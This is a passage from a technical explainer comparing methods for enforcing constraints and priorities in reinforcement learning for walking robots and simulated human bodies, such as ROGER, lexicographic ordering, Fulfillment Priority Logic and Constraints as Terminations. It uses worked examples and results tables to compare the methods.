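| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

In the last row, speed has no weight even though both metrics are within their limits. With two metrics, this happens once both reach 71% of their limits, and with eleven, as in Kim and colleagues' robots, it would happen once all of them reach 30%. Adding a constraint therefore makes the existing ones stricter in effect.

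This early reaction gives up some performance. If the invented walker made small updates under these weights, it would settle at a speed of about 1.71, with weights of 0.46 on speed and 0.54 on torque. Its torque would be 0.73, below the limit of 1, which would allow a speed of 2. But the designers would not have to choose a weight or a multiplier learning rate.

### ROGER on a heavy robot and a hopper

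Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong first tested ROGER on the simulated Unitree B1 described earlier, with a limit of 0.2 radians on roll and pitch. The ratios used a cautious estimate of each tilt that allowed for three standard deviations of random variation. Each robot trained for 500 episodes, with at least ten repetitions per method. The researchers tuned the competing methods by grid search for high reward and few violations.

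| Method | Tilt violations during training | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | Estimated probability of 0.85 | About 0.6 m/s |
| Tuned fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 time steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO | 0 in 25,000 time steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 time steps | 0.6 m/s |

The other methods violated the limits more often. A multiplier method let the robot tilt by up to about 20 degrees and had an estimated violation probability of 0.02. Fixed-weight penalties that rise steeply near the limit had violation probabilities between 0.16 and 0.60. OL-AUX, which adjusts the penalty weights to maximize speed, also allowed tilts of about 20 degrees.

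A well-tuned fixed penalty was therefore enough to keep the robot almost entirely within its limits. ROGER's advantage was speed, which Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong describe as 50% higher than that of CRPO and the fixed penalty, though the rounded figures suggest it was about twice as high. ROGER also avoids the search for a good penalty weight, which matters on a physical robot because a bad weight can make it fall.

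They then trained a physical B1 from scratch in five trials, each of which had 300 episodes and took almost an hour. The robot never fell, and its roll and pitch stayed below 10 degrees. It learned a cautious gait with short, low steps and reached about 0.3 metres per second by episode 250. In one trial, it began to rock at about episode 220. ROGER moved weight from speed to the tilt penalties, and over the next five episodes the robot slowed slightly and rocked less.

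The formal analysis of ROGER assumes that the best policy incurs almost no penalty and that small changes to the policy don't suddenly destabilize the robot. The Hopper breaks both assumptions, because it can't hop without torque and it loses its balance easily. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained hoppers for a million steps in more than 20 trials per method. ROGER's hoppers covered 6.6 metres on average, 20% more than those trained with Gymnasium's standard reward. They used 57% less torque, tilted 59% less and violated their limits less often, but ROGER could not guarantee that they would stay upright.

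The torque limit was 1.0, the highest possible value, so the torque result is not evidence of better compliance. A limit that can't be broken gives CRPO no incentive to reduce torque, which probably explains why its hoppers used more than twice as much. ROGER penalises any torque above zero, even when the target is met. That is useful if the designers want torque as low as possible, but wastes effort if they only want it below the limit.

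### Saving effort only after the robot can walk

The main task can also be the target served first. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained simulated human bodies with 18 to 90 muscles to walk at 1.2 metres per second or faster with little muscle effort. Performance collapsed when they penalised effort strongly from the start, although the same penalty led to efficient walking when introduced later in training.

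Their solution was to start the effort weight at zero and adjust it after each episode. The algorithm tracks a moving average of the walking return and compares it with a threshold:

- If the average has been above the threshold for some time, the effort weight rises by one step.
- If the average has only recently passed the threshold, the weight stays the same and later steps become smaller.
- If the average is below the threshold, the weight falls by one step.

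The effort weight increases only while the body walks well. The changes to the weight shrink over time, so it settles instead of repeatedly ruining the gait. The algorithm also learns from stored experience, and it applies the current effort weight whenever it reuses that experience.

The speed reward is also capped. It is about 0.24 for standing still, 0.78 at 0.7 metres per second, and 1 at 1.2 metres per second or above, so the body can't make up for wasted effort by going faster than that.

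The same reward worked for all four models, although the effort weight rose more slowly for the more complex ones. Joint movements matched human data for about 70% of the gait cycle in the two simpler models, 50% in the 90-muscle model and 43% in the 80-muscle model. These numbers come from the most human-like policies in ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. Schumacher and colleagues also tried constant effort weights, some of which led to low muscle activity but gaits less like human walking.

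The researchers still had to tune four other weights manually, using human walking data. They also had to penalise forces that would cause pain, because giving a target precedence doesn't help with a metric that nobody included. Without that penalty, a body could save muscle effort by bending its knees too far backwards and resting on the joint limits.

### Ranking objectives and capping each one

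A lexicographic ordering works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Thresholded lexicographic learning caps the score on every objective except the last, counting any score above the objective's threshold as equal to the threshold. It compares two policies on the highest-ranked objective first and prefers the one with the higher capped score. If they tie, it compares them on the next objective. Policies that tie on all the capped objectives are ranked by their uncapped scores on the last one.

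In this invented example, staying level ranks first, saving power second and speed third:

| Gait | Time spent level (target 95%) | Power saved (target 50%) | Speed (m/s) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40% | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 96% | 60% | 1.2 | 1 |
| C | 95% | 80% | 0.9 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 90% | 2.0 | 4 |

Gait D is the only one that misses the first target, so it comes last despite being the fastest. Gait A misses the second target. B and C meet both, and B wins because it is faster. Gait C saves more power than B, but savings beyond the target don't improve its rank. Economists call this satisficing, which means settling for what is good enough on one measure before turning to another. If the three scores were added up, with percentages as fractions, gait D would win.

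Without the caps, gait A would win because it spends the most time level. A hypothetical walker that ranked low torque first with no threshold would stand still, since any movement uses torque. With a threshold of 1 on its torque cost, it would walk at a speed of 2.

### Why Q-learning loses its guarantee

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It relies on the Bellman equation:

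Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The equation holds for an ordinary return because the best way to continue from s′ doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

With a threshold, the best action can depend on how many points the agent has already collected. Suppose an agent needs 10 points on its first objective and reaches a junction where a fast route gives 4 more points and a slow route gives 8. It should take the fast route if it arrives with 6 points, but it needs the slow route if it arrives with 2. Q-learning stores only one value for each route at the junction, so it can't choose correctly in both cases. Including a running total in the state, as described earlier, would solve this.

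In the two-action problem, if cost ranks first with an acceptable level of 0.5, an equal mixture of A and B beats always choosing either one. But Q-learning normally ends with a policy that picks one best action in each state, so it can't represent that mixture.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) shows that thresholded Q-learning also fails on a common type of task. In a small maze, the agent's first objective is to reach the goal and its second is to avoid penalised squares. Suppose the goal gives 10 points, the threshold is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. The final move into the goal is worth 10, the move before it at most 9 and the one before that at most 8.1, so every move except the last appears to miss the threshold. The agent therefore tries to reach the goal quickly and ignores the penalised squares, although a safe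 detour exists.

Without discounting, every move that leaves the goal within reach is worth 10, because the agent could still go there later. All these moves meet the threshold, so the agent may avoid the penalised squares forever without reaching the goal. The method can work if the second objective is to finish quickly, since that gives the agent a reason to go to the goal.

Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly instead of learning these values. At each update, their algorithm identifies the highest-ranked unmet objective and finds the policy change that would improve it fastest. If that change would harm a higher-ranked objective, the algorithm adjusts its direction so that both improve. If no such direction exists, it leaves the policy unchanged. They prove that this protects the higher-ranked objectives when the steps are small and each objective is a smooth function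 with a single peak, but reinforcement learning objectives often don't have this shape.

In the type of maze where thresholded Q-learning fails, four of the method's ten training runs found a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. In another maze, where avoiding the penalised squares took priority over finishing quickly, seven of ten did. The method can therefore solve problems that thresholded Q-learning can't, but it isn't reliable even in a small maze.

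### Ranking without thresholds

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) recovers the guarantee by removing the thresholds. The agent maximises its first objective, then maximises the second among the policies that are best on the first, and so on. Ordinary Q-learning can handle the first objective. If the agent then keeps only the actions that are best for that objective in each state, it has an ordinary decision process with fewer actions, and Q-learning can maximise the second objective within it.

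They prove that this method finds the best policy in the ranking under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
- Future rewards are discounted, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.
- The algorithm treats two actions as tied if their estimated values differ by less than a small tolerance, and this tolerance is smaller than any real difference between actions.

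The algorithm needs the tolerance because learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, but designers usually can't know the smallest real difference in advance. If the tolerance is too large, the proof covers only the first two objectives, and each may fall short of its ideal value by up to the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the shortfall can be up to 1 point.

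Skalse, Hammond and colleagues also developed versions that adjust the policy directly and use Lagrange multipliers to protect the higher-ranked objectives. They prove that these versions have the same convergence guarantee as the underlying algorithm. In randomly generated problems, learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives.

A strict ranking can still lead to a useless policy. In GridNav, a grid world with unsafe squares, a random push moves the agent on 10% of time steps, so even a good route to the goal can be risky. An agent that ranked safety first and used a neural-network version of Q-learning was the safest of those tested, but it earned no reward. Two policy-based agents with the same ranking were less safe but earned more reward than the other constrained agents. Since all three agents had the same ranking, the differences must come from how well each algorithm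 learned it.

### When is a strict ranking appropriate?

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study which preferences call for a lexicographic ordering. Their central condition, Safety First, describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every completely safe plan. Together with standard assumptions about rational choice, this condition implies that an agent needs two numbers: the probability of staying safe and the expected reward if it does. The second matters only when plans tie on the first.

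In one example, an agent can go left or right. It goes left when that route is safer, even though it gives up a high reward on the right, and goes right when both routes are equally safe.

Such an agent is easier to plan for than one with limits on averages. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite problem with discounting, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. In a constrained problem, the best policy may need randomness and may depend on the starting state. The difference arises because a strict ranking violates only the continuity condition, while constraints on averages can also violate independence. The result doesn't extend to thresholded rankings, which can require random mixtures, as the two-action problem shows.

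Shakerinava and colleagues consider lexicographic objectives appropriate only when designers refuse any trade-off, which they accept may be less common in practice. Their examples are a critical safety requirement that takes priority over everything else, and a task where reaching the goal takes priority over how long it takes. They also note that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and doesn't change.

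Ranking safety strictly first rarely suits walking robots. If a robot is slightly less likely to fall when it stands still, this ranking makes it stand still. Its designers would probably accept a small risk of falling, and a threshold on that risk would express their preference better.

### When a target can't be met

A target that no policy can meet may block everything ranked below it. Suppose a robot has to walk at 2 metres per second or faster and then save as much power as possible, but its motors allow only 1.5 metres per second. CRPO would use every update to increase speed and none to save power. It would also have no final policy to choose, because no policy would pass its check. Under Schumacher and colleagues' rule, the effort weight would never rise if the robot could not reach the threshold for good walking.

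A thresholded ranking would at least return a policy, but perhaps a poor one. A gait that reaches 1.50 metres per second using 300 watts would rank above one that reaches 1.49 using 100 watts, because neither meets the target and the first is closer to it. Power would matter only between gaits with exactly the same speed.

ROGER has a related weakness. If a robot's tilt limit were 1 degree, the weight on speed would drop to zero whenever its body tilted that far, so it might never learn more than tiny steps. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong think engineers are unlikely to choose such a limit, because they understand the physical quantities being limited. They also report that strict limits can slow learning. When they halved both of the hopper's limits, it spent longer reducing its penalties before it began to cover more distance.

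An agent can still improve on lower-ranked objectives when it can't make progress on the first one. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues trained agents to drive through a busy intersection, with avoiding collisions ranked above reaching the destination. All the agents crashed about as often as one that acted at random, but they learned to reach the destination more often. The researchers call this failing gracefully, but an engineer might prefer that a real car stay put until it can avoid collisions.

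Designers can prevent blocking by replacing a fixed threshold with slack, an allowed distance from the best achievable result. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of asking to arrive at most 20% slower than the fastest possible time, instead of within 30 minutes. With 5% slack on speed, both gaits in the example above would be fast enough, and the robot would choose the one that uses 100 watts. Slack always gives an achievable target, but that target may be lower than the designers need. Tercan and Prabhu report that the slack values with proven guarantees are usually too tight to be useful.

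Alternatively, engineers can find out which target causes the problem. Tercan and Prabhu suggest solving a series of constrained problems, starting with the most important target and adding the others in order until no policy can meet them all. With K objectives, this means solving at most about K problems, each of which may need its own training run. The engineers can then relax the target that caused the failure. However, a failed training run doesn't prove that a target is impossible, because the agent may have missed a policy that meets it.

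## What if the combined score stays low while any target fails?

Under a strict ranking, lower objectives don't count until the higher ones are good enough, so one impossible target can block everything below it. A less rigid approach counts every objective from the start but combines them so that a single bad result greatly lowers the whole score. El Mabsout and colleagues do this with a particular kind of average. Other researchers cut the agent's reward whenever it breaks a requirement, so doing well elsewhere earns little until the agent meets that requirement.

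### An average that follows the weakest score

El Mabsout and colleagues propose Fulfillment Priority Logic (FPL), a small formal language for stating what an agent should achieve. Designers first score each objective's fulfilment from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success). If a certain speed is enough, they can let the speed score reach 1 there, so that going faster earns nothing extra.

FPL combines the scores with a power mean:

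M_p(f₁, …, fₙ) = ((f₁ᵖ + … + fₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. At p = 1, the combined score is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean (the *n*-th root of the product of the *n* scores), which FPL uses for p = 0. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and for very negative p it is close to the lowest score. If p is 0 or less, a single score of 0 makes the combined score 0. A hopper that stands still might score 1 for saving effort and 0 for speed, which gives an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.

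The choice of p also affects which improvements pay. The slope of the power mean with respect to a score f is proportional to f^(p−1). If one objective is at 0.9 and another at 0.1, the slope for the lagging one is 9^(1−p) times as steep:

| p | Combined score | Slope for the objective at 0.9 | Slope for the objective at 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 9 |
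| −1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 81 |

With the ordinary average, an agent gains as much from improving a high score as from improving a low one by the same amount. With p = −1, a small improvement in the lagging objective is worth 81 times as much as the same improvement in the leading one. This ratio shrinks as the lagging objective catches up and reaches 1 when the scores are equal. The agent therefore shifts its effort to the weakest objective straight away, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would need time to grow.

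In FPL, the score of "A and B" is a power mean of the two scores with p at 0 or below, the score of "not A" is 1 minus the score of A, and "A or B" is shorthand for "not (not A and not B)". At p = 0, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3 for "and" and 0.7 for "or". Designers can also nest formulas. The Hopper formula combines the speeds of the body parts into one score and the torques of the three joints into another, then joins the two.

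### Letting one objective wait

Designers can lower an objective's priority with an offset δ, which replaces its score f with

(f + max(δ, 0)) / (1 + δ)

With δ = 0.5, a score of 0 becomes 1/3, while a score of 1 stays at 1. This makes the objective look better than it is, so the agent has less reason to work on it. Suppose saving fuel has this offset, landing accurately has none, and both score 0.1. At p = 0, a small gain in accuracy then raises the combined score six times as much as an equal gain in fuel. If fuel stays at 0.1, the two gains have the same effect once accuracy reaches 0.6.

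El Mabsout and colleagues describe this as a form of lexicographic ordering, but it is much softer than a strict ordering. Fuel affects the score from the start, and a large enough fuel saving can outweigh a small loss of accuracy.

Their formula for a simulated moon lander gives no offset to getting near the landing pad. It gives an offset of 0.1 each to getting very near, touching down with the legs and having landed, and an offset of 0.5 to saving fuel. If all five scores are 0.05 and p = 0, a small improvement in getting near raises the combined score three times as much as the same improvement in any objective with an offset of 0.1, and 11 times as much as the same improvement in saving fuel.

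The definition allows offsets as low as −1, and negative offsets should raise an objective's priority. But with a negative offset, the published formula can produce a score above the maximum of 1. For example, δ = −0.5 turns a score of 0.8 into 1.6. This error doesn't affect the lander because its offsets are all positive.

### When two objectives compete

El Mabsout and colleagues' competition model, introduced earlier, shows what the choice of average does to the final compromise. The two scores are f₀ = b₀(1 − αb₁) and f₁ = b₁(1 − αb₀), where b₀ and b₁ are the base levels. With a competition strength of α = 0.75, some of the options are:

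| Base levels | Scores | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 and 2/3 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The ordinary mean is half of b₀ + b₁ − 1.5·b₀b₁. As before, it is highest when one base level is 1 and the other is 0. For the geometric mean, the product of the scores can be rearranged as

f₀f₁ = b₀(1 − 0.75b₀) · b₁(1 − 0.75b₁)

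Each half of this product depends on only one base level and peaks at 1/3 when that level is 2/3, so the geometric mean is highest at the compromise in the last row. The power mean for any negative p is also highest there, because lowering p never raises a power mean and doesn't change it when the scores are equal.

The compromise's two scores add up to only 2/3, compared with 1 for the lopsided option. It may also be inadequate, because if the designers need at least 0.5 on both objectives, no setting achieves that, and the combined score never gets above 1/3. An engineer would at least see from the low combined score that something was wrong, which may not be clear from an ordinary return.

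The choice of average matters less when the objectives don't conflict. If some policy scores 1 on everything, it is best under the ordinary, geometric and harmonic means, because each reaches 1 only when every score is 1. In that case, the ceiling on the speed score, rather than the choice of average, stops an agent from piling up surplus speed. The power mean can still help during training by directing effort to the objective with the lowest score.

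### Why FPL combines long-run values

Suppose a hopper alternates between a crouch, which scores 0 for speed and 1 for saving effort, and a leap, which scores the reverse. The geometric mean of the two scores is 0 at every step, so an agent that combined them step by step would earn nothing from hopping and would prefer a shuffle that scores 0.4 on both. But over many steps, hopping averages about 0.5 on each objective, and the geometric mean of those averages is also about 0.5.

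FPL therefore combines long-run values. For each objective, a program estimates the discounted sum of future scores and multiplies it by 1 − γ. A score of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so the result lies between 0 and 1. An agent can then accept a temporarily low score on one objective if it leads to a better balance later.

However, good moments on an objective can offset bad ones. A motor that runs far above its torque target half the time and rests the other half also averages about 0.5. The method therefore works better for targets on averages than for limits on brief, damaging peaks.

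To train agents this way, El Mabsout and colleagues developed Balanced Policy Gradient, an extension of DDPG. A neural network called the critic estimates the long-run value of each objective separately, and the algorithm changes the policy to raise the combined score. Errors in these estimates distort the priority each objective gets. If the critic estimates 0.4 for an objective that is actually at 0.1, the combined score's slope with respect to that objective at p = 0 falls from 9 times to 2.25 times the slope for an objective at 0.9.

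The researchers tested this on the Hopper after deliberately weakening one of the algorithm's stabilising steps. After 38,000 steps, the critic's average error was 0.627, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also trained the critic on the actual scores from earlier episodes, the error fell to 0.146. Those episodes came from older policies with added randomness, so their scores tend to be too low, which offsets the critic's overestimates. But an engineer has to choose how strongly to apply this correction.

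Their theorems are about the averages and don't show that training finds the best policy. Like the thresholds discussed earlier, a power mean can make the best next action depend on how well the agent has already done on each objective. The critic's estimates of the future don't include that past performance.

### How much does a high combined score guarantee?

A high power mean leaves limited room for any single failure. El Mabsout and colleagues prove that if the combined score is y, then

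lowest score ≥ (n(yᵖ − 1) + 1)^(1/p)

For a given combined score, one score can be lowest when all the others are 1. Solving the power mean formula for that score gives its lower bound. With two objectives, p = −2 and a combined score of 0.9, the combined score raised to the power p is 0.9⁻², or about 1.235. The lower score raised to the same power is then 2 · 0.235 + 1, or about 1.469, so the lowest possible score is 1/√1.469, or about 0.825.

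The paper gives 0.38 for this example, but that figure is correct for a combined score of 0.5. At 0.9, the guarantee is much stronger than the paper states. The table shows the lowest possible score in several cases. At p = 0, where the formula can't be used directly, the bound is yⁿ.

| p | Two objectives, combined score 0.9 | Two objectives, combined score 0.5 | Ten objectives, combined score 0.9 |
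|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| −1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| −2 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

With two objectives and a combined score of 0.9, even the ordinary average guarantees that each objective scores at least 0.80, so a negative p adds little. It matters more when the combined score is mediocre or there are many objectives.

The guarantee is also weaker when training reaches a lower combined score. At p = 0, a hopper with a combined score of 0.625, the average in El Mabsout and colleagues' experiment, could score as low as 0.39 for its torques as a group and 0.06 for a single joint. At p = −1, these minimums are 0.45 and 0.22. The researchers used one of these two values of p in each task.

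### The Hopper experiment

The table adds fulfilment scores to the Hopper results given earlier, which came from the same algorithm with and without the FPL formula:

| Average result | Trained with FPL | Trained with the standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Hopper reward | 2,288.80 | 750.35 |
| Combined fulfilment | 0.625 | 0.194 |

The first row is more convincing evidence for FPL than the second, because FPL's agents won on a measure that only the other agents had trained on. In the second row, FPL's agents had the advantage of having trained on the measure used.

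The FPL formula has no bonus for staying upright, which may explain part of the difference. Its agents still have a reason not to fall, because a fall ends the episode and every objective counts as 0 from then on. With γ = 0.99, a hopper that scores perfectly for 100 steps and then falls has a long-run value of only 0.63.

FPL agents also learned quickly. They passed 2,000 points on the Hopper after 27,400 steps, less than half as many as CrossQ needed. On the moon lander, they reached 200 points after 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for CrossQ and 128,000 for DDPG. However, El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm ends up performing worse when training continues. They report only preliminary tests on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and a four-legged robot, in which the agents moved forward consistently.

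All the competing algorithms maximised an ordinary reward. None used Lagrange multipliers or another method for enforcing constraints, so it is unclear whether FPL would do better than methods that do. El Mabsout and colleagues also did not compare FPL with methods that produce a range of policies for designers to pick from because, they said, those methods pursue a different goal.

FPL doesn't eliminate tuning either. Designers have to choose p, the offsets, the grouping and the scale of each score. In a pendulum-balancing task, El Mabsout and colleagues square the angle score, which doubles its influence at p = 0. The square is a fixed weight in another form, although they say leaving it out would only slow learning.

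### Multiplying by the more important scores

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, also use scores between 0 and 1 but multiply them in order of importance. They sort requirements into three classes:

- **Safety** requirements must hold throughout, such as not falling.
- The **target** is the main goal, such as reaching the end of a field.
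- **Comfort** requirements should hold as often as possible, such as keeping the body level.

A safety score is 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it doesn't. The other scores drop gradually as a violation gets worse. For a two-legged walker with one safety score S, one target score T and four comfort scores C₁ to C₄, the overall score of a state, called its potential, is

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄)

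An upright walker with a target score of 0.4 and comfort scores of 0.5 has a potential of 1 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.2. If its target score is 0, the comfort scores add nothing, and if it has fallen, the potential is 0.

The agent receives 1 point whenever it is in a state that meets the target, plus the change in potential, Ψ(new state) − Ψ(old state), rather than the potential itself. As with the running totals discussed earlier, the changes add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, so an agent can't collect points by repeatedly raising and lowering it.

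Ng, Harada and Russell proved in a 1999 paper that adding such differences doesn't change which policy is best if the potential has the same value at the end of every episode. This also limits what the hierarchy can achieve, because the underlying reward depends only on the target. Comfort can help an agent choose between equally good policies, but it can't make a comfortable policy better than one that meets the target more often. Safety does affect which policy is best, because a violation ends the episode and the agent loses any points it could still have earned.

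Berducci and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. The table shows how often the trained agents stayed safe and reached their target. The expert reward either came with the task or was written by hand. One of the weighted sums gave more weight to the more important classes.

| Task | Hierarchical shaping | Expert reward | Weighted sum, equal weights | Weighted sum, decreasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
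| Two-legged walker, flat ground | 96% | 99% | 40% | 43% |
| Two-legged walker, holes and obstacles | 85% | 29% | 3% | 3% |
| Moon lander | 91% | 72% | 91% | 91% |
| Driving alone | 73% | 74% | 69% | 75% |
| Following another car | 99% | 97% | 73% | 81% |

The hierarchy made the biggest difference for the walkers. On the lander and in driving alone, weighted sums did as well or slightly better. The researchers tried only two sets of weights, so a search might have found better ones. They note that the results depend on the training budget, and the expert reward might have caught up on rough ground with more training.

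The researchers also trained agents without the comfort requirements. The walker on flat ground kept its body at an acceptable angle 80% of the time with the requirements and 33% without. That is a large effect for requirements that, by the theorem, shouldn't change the best policy. The agents may have settled on the more comfortable of several equally successful gaits. Another possible cause is that the researchers trained with γ = 0.99, although the form of the theorem they use assumes no discounting. In effect, this mismatch adds 1% of the current potential to the reward at every step, which rewards comfort directly.

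The hierarchy doesn't settle conflicts within a class, because comfort scores are added up. With comfort requirements, the car driving alone stayed below its maximum speed 99% of the time instead of 36%. But it stayed above its minimum speed only 48% of the time, down from 89%.

A follow-up paper, *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022), took safety out of the potential and made it a separate constraint with its own limit. It also included the discount factor in the shaping formula. The paper's algorithm accepts a new policy only if a statistical test indicates that its safety costs are no higher than before. In a pole-balancing task with a poorly chosen learning rate, this algorithm improved steadily while an ordinary algorithm's safety costs swung widely. With a well-chosen rate, the ordinary algorithm learned faster.

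### Losing future reward after a violation

Ending an episode after a single violation is a severe penalty. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, turn this into a general method, Constraints as Terminations, in which a violation ends the reward only with some probability. The agent maximises

E[ Σₜ (γ(1 − δ₀) · γ(1 − δ₁) · … · γ(1 − δₜ)) · rₜ ]

where δₜ is the termination probability at step t. The simulated robot carries on moving in any case. The learning algorithm just multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δₜ. Rewards must not be negative, because otherwise an agent could benefit from breaking a limit to cut its losses.

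The termination probability depends on the worst violation:

δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(1, excessᵢ / recent largest excessᵢ)

Here excessᵢ is how far the robot exceeds the *i*-th limit, or 0 if it stays within it, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability for that limit. Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the robot uses 3.5, the largest recent excess is 1, and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.125. If the robot earns 1 point per step and γ = 0.99, it can expect a total of 100 points. A single violation of this size removes about 12 of them, and the same violation at every step reduces the total to about 6.5.

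As the robot improves, its largest recent excess shrinks, so a violation of a given size is penalized more heavily. The method can therefore enforce a limit more strongly as training continues, even though it has no Lagrange multipliers.

Suppose the invented walker is penalized only for torque cost above the limit of 1. Each unit of excess adds 1 percentage point to the termination probability, and the reward is the walker's speed. With γ = 0.99, a steady speed of 2 earns about 200 points in the long run, while a speed of 4 earns less than 100, despite doubling the reward at each step. The best speed is exactly 2, the fastest that stays within the limit. On softer or firmer ground, the best speed is again the fastest compliant one. Any rate above half a percentage point per unit of excess gives the same result.

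A fixed weight on torque needed a different value for each kind of ground. Much of this improvement comes from not penalizing torque below the limit. Subtracting a penalty for only the excess torque would also work on all three kinds of ground if the penalty's weight were at least 1.41. But that minimum weight depends on how fast the walker can go, while the required termination rate doesn't, because the agent always stands to lose a share of the reward it could earn.

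### What happens when every violation is fatal

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms. They set pᵢ to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive forces on the feet. For the other constraints, including torque, it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could explore before the limits became stricter. These are the results on flat ground in simulation, averaged over four seeds:

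| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all future reward | 0 | Not reported |
| pᵢ = 1 for every constraint | 0 | Not reported |
| N-P3O, a penalty method | 593.2 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |

An untrained robot always breaks some limit. If every violation reduces the reward to zero, clumsy and slightly less clumsy movements score the same, and the robot has nothing to learn from. FPL could have a similar problem, because if two of an agent's objectives are at exactly 0, improving only one leaves a geometric mean at 0.

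The comparison with N-P3O is less decisive, because Chane-Sane and colleagues built that version themselves and had to turn two of its constraints into rewards to get it to learn.

They then ran trained policies on a real robot, which had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79.4% of trials and was over its torque limit 0.5% of the time. When climbing stairs sideways, it succeeded in only 42.5% of trials and often didn't try to climb. Making speed commands a constraint instead of a reward raised success on the sideways stairs to 85% and overall success to 90.6%, but also increased the time over the torque limit to 1.7%. Severe losses for violations can therefore lead a robot to avoid the task, unless failing at the task also counts as a violation.

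The researchers applied constraints for a natural walking style only on flat ground. When they enforced these constraints everywhere, the success rate dropped to 34.4%, because a robot can't climb onto a platform while keeping its body level.

### Rewards that depend on survival

Chane-Sane and colleagues choose the termination probabilities by judgement, and their formula doesn't contain a limit on how often violations may occur. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out what an agent trained this way is actually optimising. They give each step a continuation probability α, which multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor:

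r becomes αr, and γ becomes γα

Setting α to 1 − δ gives the same structure as Constraints as Terminations. In the experiments that use α, α = exp(−λ · total violation), with the total taken over all the limits at that step. With λ = 0.2, a total violation of 1 gives a continuation probability of about 82%, and a total of 3 gives about 55%.

Suppose the agent "survives" each step with probability α, and its performance is measured at a random time, with later times less likely. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the altered reward corresponds to a constrained problem in which the agent maximises the reward it receives at that time if it has survived, subject to a minimum probability of surviving until then. The Lagrange multiplier for this constraint, η, is a constant bonus added to the reward at every step before multiplying by α, and this one multiplier is enough for any number of limits.

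The limits share one survival probability. An agent can't offset a torque violation with surplus speed, because speed above its minimum doesn't count as negative violation. But it can accept more violation of one limit in return for less of another. Designers who want 99% compliance with one limit and 90% with another would have to rescale the violations.

Milosevic and colleagues applied the method to simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus muscle effort, and the limits covered walking speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of the feet on the ground. The reward alone would favour standing still, so the method relies on the speed limit to make the body walk. Suppose standing still uses no effort but counts as a speed violation of 1 at every step. With λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, standing still earns about 4 points in the long run, while a gait with an effort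 of 0.3 that breaks no limit earns about 70.

They compared one of their two algorithms, VT-MPO, with the adaptive effort weight that Schumacher and colleagues developed. The measure was the share of the gait cycle in which the movements resembled those of real people:

| Model | VT-MPO | Adaptive effort weight |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% | 64.6% |

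The best results were therefore about equally realistic. VT-MPO trained more steadily, and on the 90-muscle model it reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the adaptive weight. The researchers ran only three seeds per method, and the figures come from each method's best point in training. They also had to set the limits for each body beforehand, and they raised λ gradually during the first 5 million steps.

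### Surviving is not the same as staying within a budget

Two policies can have about the same survival probability but very different average violations. With λ = 0.2, a policy that always accumulates a total violation of 5 survives with probability exp(−1), or about 37%. Another policy might have no violations in 37% of runs and a total of 1,000 in the rest. It also survives with probability of about 37%, but its average violation is about 630. If the budget for the average violation were 25, the first policy would be well within it and the second would average about 25 times the budget.

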